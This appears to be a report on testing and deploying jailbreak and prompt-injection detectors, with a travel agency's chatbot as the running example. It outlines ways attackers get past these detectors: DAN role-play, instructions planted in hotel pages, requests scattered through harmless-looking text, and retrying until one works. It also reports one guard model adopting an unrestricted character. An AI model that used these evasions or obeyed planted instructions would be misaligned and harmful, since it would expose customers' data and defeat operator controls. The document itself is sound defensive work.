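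| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, novel | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

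Qwen3Guard caught nine in ten harmful public prompts but about a third of the novel ones. Nemotron's detection rate fell much less than its accuracy. Llama Guard 3's detection rate showed no clear fall. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, and its accuracy dropped 26 points because the sets had different mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts. So Young's claim that every model got substantially worse doesn't hold for detection.

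The novel prompts also test something different, because most are requests presented as research or corporate security work. Only 10, including a DAN prompt, are direct attempts to override the model's rules. The labels are debatable as well. One of the "boundary cases" asks which household chemicals people should never mix, a question many safety officers would want a chatbot to answer. The paper counts nearly nine in ten of the verdicts on that category as harmful prompts wrongly allowed.

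Young suspects that some guard models had trained on the public prompts but says he can't prove it. The novel prompts may instead be harder. Either way, a buyer who chose Qwen3Guard for its public score would have found it much worse at catching disguised requests than that score suggested. The study is less informative about DAN prompts, because most of the ten models are content filters and few of the novel prompts use a character. The public prompts are more relevant to DAN. At least seven of the ten models got 291 of them wrong, mostly role-play jailbreaks such as DAN and requests framed as research.

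### Independent tests of products

Open-source detectors are the easiest to test independently because anyone can download them. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested ten of them on instructions planted in emails and in tables. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails and 2% of those in tables. The second version of ProtectAI's detector caught 58% and 4%. PIGuard caught 96% and 94%, and the article recommends it for that reason.

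PIGuard's result is hard to interpret because the test's harmless examples were all ordinary chat prompts from another collection. The test included no harmless emails or tables, so a detector could do well by flagging anything that looked like a document. PIGuard's 79% precision on the email test implies that it also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the chat prompts. Similarly, Zhuowen Liu found that PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs.

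Independent tests of commercial attack detectors are scarce. One reason is that the services' terms restrict adversarial testing, which is why Young left them out. Another is that companies with products to sell publish many of the comparisons. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) mentions an index of 24 guardrails in which the publisher's own products lead most of the categories.

*BELLS-O* appears to be the main exception from 2026. None of its authors works for a guardrail vendor. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including Lakera Guard and general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompted to act as judges. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had a higher median detection rate than the specialised products on three of four datasets, and a lower median false positive rate. They were also slower, and the closed ones cost 10 to 100 times as much.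 On prompt injection, the two best systems were dedicated detectors. The jailbreak results fit the other evidence that large judges detect disguised requests better, but a buyer can't judge any one product from a median over many.

Waibl and colleagues built their jailbreak test from 720 plain requests, 100 of them harmless, and applied several techniques to each to get 6,406 prompts. Role-play is one of five psychological techniques that together supply only one prompt per request, so only about 144 prompts assign a character, in scenarios written by a language model. For a company worried mainly about DAN prompts, separate role-play results, if available, are therefore more useful than the overall score.

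*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety in Southeast Asian languages that deals mainly with harmful content, covers four commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Lakera. The Microsoft score it uses is the content filter's severity rating, which runs from 0 to 7, whereas Prompt Shields returns only yes or no. A buyer therefore shouldn't use the Microsoft result as evidence about Prompt Shields.

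With so little independent evidence, a company that wants to know how well a commercial detector handles unfamiliar DAN prompts will probably have to run its own tests. It should get the supplier's written permission first.

### A test the company can run

Before the test, the travel agency has to decide what counts as an attack. If a customer pastes in a DAN prompt and then asks about luggage, Meta would want Prompt Guard 2 to flag the message, while a content filter should let it through. Either label is defensible, but which one the agency chooses could affect the score more than which product it tests.

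If the agency trains its own detector, it should group its examples by source, hold out one source at a time for testing, and record the worst result as well as the average. If it buys a detector, it can't control the training data, which may include any public collection, so new prompts are the best substitute. Ten employees who haven't studied the public collections could each write ten attacks on the agency's own rules, some that ask the assistant to play a character and some that don't. They should also try the attacks on a test copy of the assistant with the detector switched off to find out which ones work.

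Near-duplicate prompts make a test look bigger than it is. Tehabsim and colleagues found that all the prompts in one published family of jailbreaks contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in a string of characters at the end. A detector that caught hundreds of them would have shown only that it recognises one request. The researchers replaced that request with 850 different ones. They also removed prompts that appeared in both the data for setting the threshold and the test data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the entries in his benchmark had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless text such as stock phrases and email headers. The agency can rank pairs of prompts by similarity of wording and of meaning, read the closest pairs, and keep one prompt from each. If it wants to measure how well the detector handles rewording, it should group each original with its variants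 and report that result separately.

The harmless half of the test should come from the agency's own traffic, with some messages reserved for setting the threshold and others for measuring false alarms. Public collections are a poor replacement, since thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on tidy instructions produced far more false alarms on real users' prompts. The harmless texts also need to look like the attacks, so that the detector can't succeed by recognising the format. To test for planted instructions, the agency can make two copies of each of its own hotel pages and invoices and insert an attack into only one.

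The detector needs a separate test for customers who write in other languages. Machine translation of English attacks is an unreliable way to build one. Waibl and colleagues had to drop 74 prompts in less common languages because the translations failed their quality check even after five attempts. If the agency has many Portuguese-speaking customers, Portuguese speakers should write some of the attacks, and the harmless sample should include real Portuguese messages. The agency should report results for each language separately, because good results in English could otherwise hide the fact that the detector flags half the messages in another language.

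The agency should then write down the threshold, the product version and any instructions to a judge before anyone sees a result. In Fomin's leave-out test, choosing the best threshold afterwards would have raised the probe's F1 score from 0.793 to 0.848. Small details of the set-up can also change the score. In Young's study, the guard model ShieldGemma-2B scored between 48.6% and 69.3%, depending on which of seven standard prompt formats he used.

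The plan should also say how to count an answer that contains no verdict. Two of the models Young tested replied to the prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases. Given a prompt much like DAN, one of them took on the unrestricted character. An attack that gets no verdict is a miss unless the agency's software blocks messages when the detector fails.

After that, the agency runs the test once. If it adjusts the detector in response to the results, the 100 attacks have become training data, and it needs new ones to measure the improvement.

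### How much 100 attacks can show

Suppose the detector catches 80 of the 100 attacks. Another 100 attacks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number, and a 95% confidence interval shows roughly how different it could be. With *d* for the measured detection rate and *n* for the number of attacks, the usual approximation is

$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}} = 0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} = 0.80 \pm 0.08.$$

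If the detector catches 80 of 100 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many attacks. Results for part of the test are less certain. If 20 of the attacks assign a character and the detector catches 16, the rate is again 80%, but the interval runs from about 62% to 98%. The approximation used for these intervals is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the detector caught all 100 attacks, the interval would have no width, although a few per cent of such attacks could still get through.

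The formula also assumes that the 100 results are independent, which they may not be if ten employees wrote ten attacks each, because people tend to reuse their own ideas. In the extreme case, the detector might catch everything from eight employees and nothing from the other two. The agency would then have only ten independent results. It can allow for this with a bootstrap, which Tehabsim and colleagues also use for their intervals. A program draws ten employees at random from the ten, allowing repeats, calculates the detection rate for their attacks, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the rates form the interval. In the extreme case, it runs from 50% to 100%, so 20 employees writing five attacks each would be a better use of the same effort.

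Suppose a rival product catches 86 of the same 100 attacks, including 10 that the first product missed, but misses 4 that the first caught. Only those 14 attacks help show which product is better, because both products caught or both missed each of the others. Two equally good detectors would split 14 disagreements at least that unevenly about 18% of the time, so the agency shouldn't pay much more for the rival on this evidence.

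Confidence intervals account only for random variation in sampling from the sources in the test. Fomin's benchmark has 105,000 prompts, so the 95% interval for his leave-out AUC is narrow, from 0.911 to 0.915. But his cross-validation figure of 0.996, from the same prompts, greatly overstated how well the probe would do on datasets it wasn't trained on. The agency's 100 attacks have a similar limit, because the employees wrote them without seeing the detector's verdicts, whereas a determined customer can keep trying until one gets through.

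## Keeping the detector useful once attackers respond

A detector can do well on unfamiliar wording but badly against a person who retries after each block, or the reverse, so these are separate tests.

Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 unfamiliar jailbreaks, and the five it misses all present the request as a fairy tale. An adaptive attacker, someone who changes the attack in response to the defence, may discover this framing after an hour and get through every time from then on. A test with retries measures how long it takes someone to find a prompt that works, while the test on unfamiliar wording measures only how often the detector catches a typical new prompt.

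### From one try to ten

Let *q* be the chance that a single try gets past the detector and also works on the model. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If an attacker has a 5% chance of success per try, the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten tries, 64% over twenty and 92% over fifty. To keep the chance over ten tries down to 5%, the operator would need to reduce the chance per try to about 0.5%.

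Independent tries are like rolls of a die, where earlier results have no effect on the next one. Real attempts aren't like that. People learn from a block, they differ in skill, and some just paste in the same prompt again. In each of these invented cases, 5% of first tries succeed:

| How the tries are related | Chance of success within ten tries |
|---|---|
| The attacker repeats one prompt, and the system always treats it the same way | 5% |
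| One attacker in ten has a 50% chance on every try, and the others have no chance | 10% |
| Every try has a separate 5% chance | 40% |
| The chance starts at 5% and rises by five points after each block | 97% |

A test that gives each attacker one try can't distinguish these cases, so the 40% is only a rough guide. Attempts by different people aren't independent either, because one person can post a working prompt for others to copy, as happened with DAN.

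Determined attackers are dangerous because they learn from blocked attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, found that well-resourced adaptive attackers defeated most of the 12 published defences tested (discussed in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*).

### Anthropic's classifiers and the people paid to break them

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for a defence under sustained attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard the company's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The engineers start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes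 prompts and answers for every subject, and software translates, paraphrases and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from these examples.

One classifier checks the prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. They are closer to content filters than to attack detectors, because they mainly recognise dangerous subjects, however the user asks about them. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code with the model.

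Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part, and the researchers estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. They commonly tried role-play and DAN templates, among other techniques.

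None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers, even at half the detail a model without safeguards would give, though nine contained more than six at that level. At full detail, no report contained more than five answers, and the most successful person got six across all their reports. A programming error let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it, which made one report at first appear to contain a universal jailbreak. A company should therefore test both the detector and the software that acts on its verdicts.

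The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, increased refusals on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The thousands of hours of paid attacks tested the prototype, so they don't show how well the cheaper version resists attackers.

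Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

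If the 300,000 chats had been independent attempts, it would be surprising to see no successes in five days and then four in the next two. Participants likely learned from earlier attempts, although the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also have drawn more effort. The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants how well they were doing and Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week. Role-play was among the most successful techniques, but participants often set it up in a system prompt, which a travel agency's customers can't normally write. So the idea behind DAN was still somewhat useful to skilled attackers two years later, when combined with newer methods.

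### The cheaper successor

Further testing showed that attackers could evade classifiers that checked the prompt and the answer separately. They could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or get an answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run, so they looked for ways to avoid using it on every conversation.

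In the final system, an activation probe monitors every exchange at almost no cost. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, also judges the exchange, and the software combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, for example, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which corresponds to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier's negative score, which indicates a harmless exchange, has outweighed the probe's positive one. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one leads to a second check, not a refusal. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05%, or one in every 110 exchanges the probe passed on.

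The probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless sentences and have opposite labels. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token *t* its own weight in the loss:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

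Here *z̄ₜ* is the probe's average raw score over the latest 16 tokens, and *τ*, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The harmless opening has a low score, so it gets little weight. In an exchange that stays harmless, a confident false alarm gets a large weight, so training corrects it strongly. This matters because a single alarm can cut off the rest of the answer.

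Paid attackers tested four designs. A jailbreak counts as "high-risk" if more than five of its eight answers have at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
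| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newer design clearly uses less compute. The advertised 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, and the reduction relative to the older pair is about 29-fold. The gain in security is less certain because the comparison relies on so few jailbreaks. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, results at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about 15% of the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments as testing went on.

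Most of the drop in refusals must come from something other than the new design. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own comparison the older design's rate was only 0.073%.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. No one found one in the two-stage design without a probe during its paid programme either, but expert attackers outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. All the researchers on the 2026 paper work for Anthropic, so outside tests would be especially valuable.

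A travel agency can't expect a refusal rate as low as 0.05% from a detector for DAN-style prompts. Its customers ask a chatbot to talk like a pirate more often than they ask about nerve agents, and a detector can mistake that harmless role-play for a jailbreak. The agency can still copy the method of defining what it permits as carefully as what it forbids. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted subjects was essential for limiting mistaken refusals.

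### Weighing blocked attackers against blocked customers

Gandalf is an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Lakera, the company behind Lakera Guard, runs it. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, used a special version to study how much security a defence adds and how much it inconveniences ordinary users. They propose that a developer choose the defence with the highest value of

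$$V = (1-\lambda)\,Q + \lambda R.$$

*Q* can be the share of attackers who never succeed, and *R* the share of harmless sessions that are never blocked. The developer chooses *λ*, the weight given to usability, between 0 and 1. Suppose a strict setting stops 95% of attackers and lets 80% of harmless sessions through, while a mild one stops 80% and lets 98% through. With *λ* at 0.5, the mild setting scores higher, at 0.890 against 0.875. With *λ* at 0.2, the strict one scores higher, at 0.920 against 0.836. The travel agency might use the mild setting for questions about luggage and the strict one for refunds.

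The formula counts whole sessions, so it accounts for attackers who retry. Counting by session also shows how many customers get false alarms, which a per-message false positive rate can understate. If a detector flags 0.4% of harmless messages, and false alarms are independent, about 3.9% of customers who send ten harmless messages will get at least one false alarm.

Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in October and November 2024, assigning the defences in random order. They resubmitted players' last prompts to three of the defences: a check for certain words, a second model as judge, and a longer system prompt. Only 14.5% of these attacks failed against each of the three, so combining defences can catch attacks that one alone would miss. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached the level that combined all three still beat it.

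Pfister and colleagues found that closing a session after its third alarm would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all three of the game's defences, because most of the players behind them had set off alarms before they found a working prompt. For an operator, this is the game's most useful result. In the earlier calculation, where each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the same rule cuts the attacker's overall chance from 40% over ten tries to about 14%.

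A real attacker may do better than the players, who had no reason to hide. Someone who expects a lockout can be more careful or open a new account. The effect on customers is also uncertain, because Pfister and colleagues built their harmless sessions by randomly combining single prompts, including 60 they had written to resemble attacks. In real traffic, false alarms are likely to fall mostly on a few people, such as the novelist writing about a disobedient robot.

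Defences can also make a chatbot's answers worse without blocking them. In the same study, a long system prompt about protecting the password made the model's answers to harmless questions noticeably shorter. An agency that adds a page of warnings to its system prompt should check the quality of ordinary answers as well as the number of refusals.

### What the model refuses without help

A detector adds protection only against attacks that the model would otherwise obey, so it may add very little against famous old prompts. Shen and colleagues found that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 already refused even simple sums when they came with an old jailbreak. Model suppliers have had nearly three more years to train against public DAN prompts.

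Elaborate new attacks have been harder to block. Without the classifiers, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of Anthropic's synthetic jailbreaks. These were deliberately hard, because Sharma and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, so the figure isn't a refusal rate for old DAN prompts.

They also measured each layer separately on a sample of prompts from the paid attackers. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training only lowered this to about 14%. An input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure was low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get past the classifiers.

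Both Claude results come from models released in 2024, so they don't show how often a 2026 model refuses an unaltered DAN prompt. The agency can find out by trying 100 old DAN prompts on a test copy of its assistant with the detector switched off. If the model complies with three of them, even a perfect detector can prevent only three harmful answers. The other 97 alarms may still be useful as warnings about customers who are trying to jailbreak the assistant.

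The same test should include the agency's own rules. A model supplier has good reason to train its model to refuse help with malware, but no reason to know that this agency never refunds a hotel booking after check-in. If a prompt to play a character "free from company policy" can get the model to approve a refund, the detector can add more protection there than against the prompts from Reddit.

### Whether a filter is a security boundary

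In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), published the month he named prompt injection, Willison rejects proposals to have a model classify the user's text or the answer. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he observes that guardrail vendors typically claim to catch about 95% of attacks, which in web application security is "very much a failing grade". Web applications can use parameterised queries, which protect a database from every possible entry, but an attacker facing a 95% filter only has to find an attack among the 5% it misses. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* adds that most guardrails use a second language model, which someone who can trick the first may also be able to trick.

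Anthropic accepts that its classifiers may not stop every universal jailbreak, but says the remaining ones take far more effort to find. Those jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguising attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The large difference suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

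Anthropic also argues that failed attempts are warnings. A company can investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and retrain the classifiers when it finds a gap. The Gandalf sessions support this, since a detector would have flagged most of the successful attackers before they succeeded.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and OWASP are closer to Willison on system design, but neither tells companies to do without detectors. David C, writing for the Centre, includes detection among the approaches researchers are trying, and wants companies to treat prompt injection as a risk that no product can remove. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

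OWASP said in its 2025 entry on prompt injection that it was unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. The 2026 edition, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. OWASP also admits that prompt injection wouldn't make its top ten on recorded incidents alone, and attributes the low count to companies' defensive efforts. If that is right, the low count is evidence that defences work, but it would also be low if few attackers had tried or if victims hadn't reported attacks.

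Much of the disagreement comes from treating moderation and security as the same problem. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison distinguishes moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, from security, which stops an attack from making the model leak private data or misuse a tool.

For a chatbot that only answers questions about luggage, the defenders have the better argument. A detector that prevents most embarrassing replies is worth having even if a persistent customer gets one after twenty tries. The agency also gets warnings, because the customer has to practise on the agency's own chatbot.

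The argument is much weaker for an agent. Willison's example is an agent that can read public bug reports, open private code and publish changes. If an attacker files a report containing instructions, the agent may follow them and copy the private code into a public place. The travel assistant would have the same combination of abilities if it could read hotel websites, look up customers' bookings and send emails.

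Suppose 1,000 customers ask about a hotel whose page contains a planted instruction. If the detector misses the text once, it will probably miss it every time. The 95% was an average over many different attacks, and it doesn't limit the damage from this one. Some detectors are free to download, so the attacker may also have practised elsewhere, leaving no failed attempts in the agency's logs. Making attacks harder still helps, but it may help only a little if one success exposes every customer's passport number. Willison is right on this point, and the agency has to limit what the assistant can access.

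The value of a partial success also depends on the system. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's first programme made a single universal jailbreak its goal, because a method that gets answers to only some of the forbidden questions also exposes a gap. The programme did pay smaller bounties for partial success. Anthropic was concerned about a person without expertise who needs correct help at every step of a long process. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful attacker. At that rate, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is only about 0.6%. Someone seeking a refund from the travel agency needs to succeed only once, so a partial jailbreak may be enough.

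### The work after launch

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed calls, such as a request for a tool that the assistant isn't allowed to use, deserve particular attention. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording the model's version and looking for suspicious series of events as well as individual events. The agency should add the detector's version, score and threshold to each entry, or it won't be able to explain an old verdict after an update. The logs will contain personal details, so few employees should have access to them.

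An employee labels each alarm, or a random sample if there are too many, as an attack, a harmless message or unclear. Missed attacks are harder to find because they don't raise an alarm. The agency can look for them in complaints, in refunds that the accounts department later reverses, and in answers that an output check blocks. When a new jailbreak spreads online, someone should try it on the test copy before customers do.

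A missed attack can be added to the training data, but a detector learns little from one example beyond its exact wording. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers improved when they rewrote the examples in more ways. The agency could have a language model write 20 variants of the missed prompt and 20 harmless messages that use the same technique, then train the detector on half and test it on the rest. If the agency rents its detector, it can report the miss to the supplier and add a temporary rule for the exact wording.

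Before installing a new detector or changing the threshold, the agency should run a regression test, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The test uses a fixed collection of old attacks, recent misses and harmless messages. The agency should look at the results for each kind of attack separately. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one jailbreak family to a detector, detection of the others fell, and a single overall score could have hidden that. The agency should also repeat the test when the supplier updates the main model, because attacks that failed on the old model may work on the new one. Even if the results are good, the agency still needs to test with new attacks.

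Monitoring by session catches people who retry. With a 0.4% false positive rate and independent errors, fewer than one in 100,000 harmless ten-message sessions would have three alarms. Three alarms are therefore strong evidence of unusual activity, but the person might be a novelist or a teacher, whose false alarms aren't independent. The agency could respond to the third alarm by switching off the refund tool and passing the chat to an employee, who decides whether to suspend the account. It should count alarms by account or booking, since anyone can start a new chat. OWASP's 2026 list also advises limiting how many requests one source can make in a given time. These limits are mainly for controlling costs and preventing overload, but they also slow retries.

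If an attacker plants an instruction in a hotel's web page, the useful action is to block the page and find every other session that loaded it.

The most dependable controls don't require anyone to recognise the attack. One is least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. SC Media, reporting OWASP's 2025 guidance, describes narrowly limited access keys and ordinary application code between the model and each function. The agency's code could reject any booking number that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer, so no prompt could make the assistant open someone else's booking. OWASP moved excessive agency, its term for giving a model too many functions, permissions or freedoms, from sixth place to third in 2026.

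David C quotes a rule for setting these limits, which is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A hotel has no right to read the agency's customer records, so the assistant shouldn't be able to read them while it processes the hotel's page. The agency could have one model call read the page without any tools and return only the cancellation deadline and fee, as a date and a number. A separate call, which never receives the page, could then work out the refund. A dishonest hotel could still supply a false fee, but it couldn't put an instruction in a field that accepts only numbers.

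SC Media also reports that OWASP wants a person to approve high-risk actions. The employee who approves a large refund should check the amount and payment record in the booking system, not the assistant's summary, which a successful attack may have influenced. The agency should also keep the number of approvals low, because an employee who has to approve 200 refunds a day will soon stop checking the bookings.
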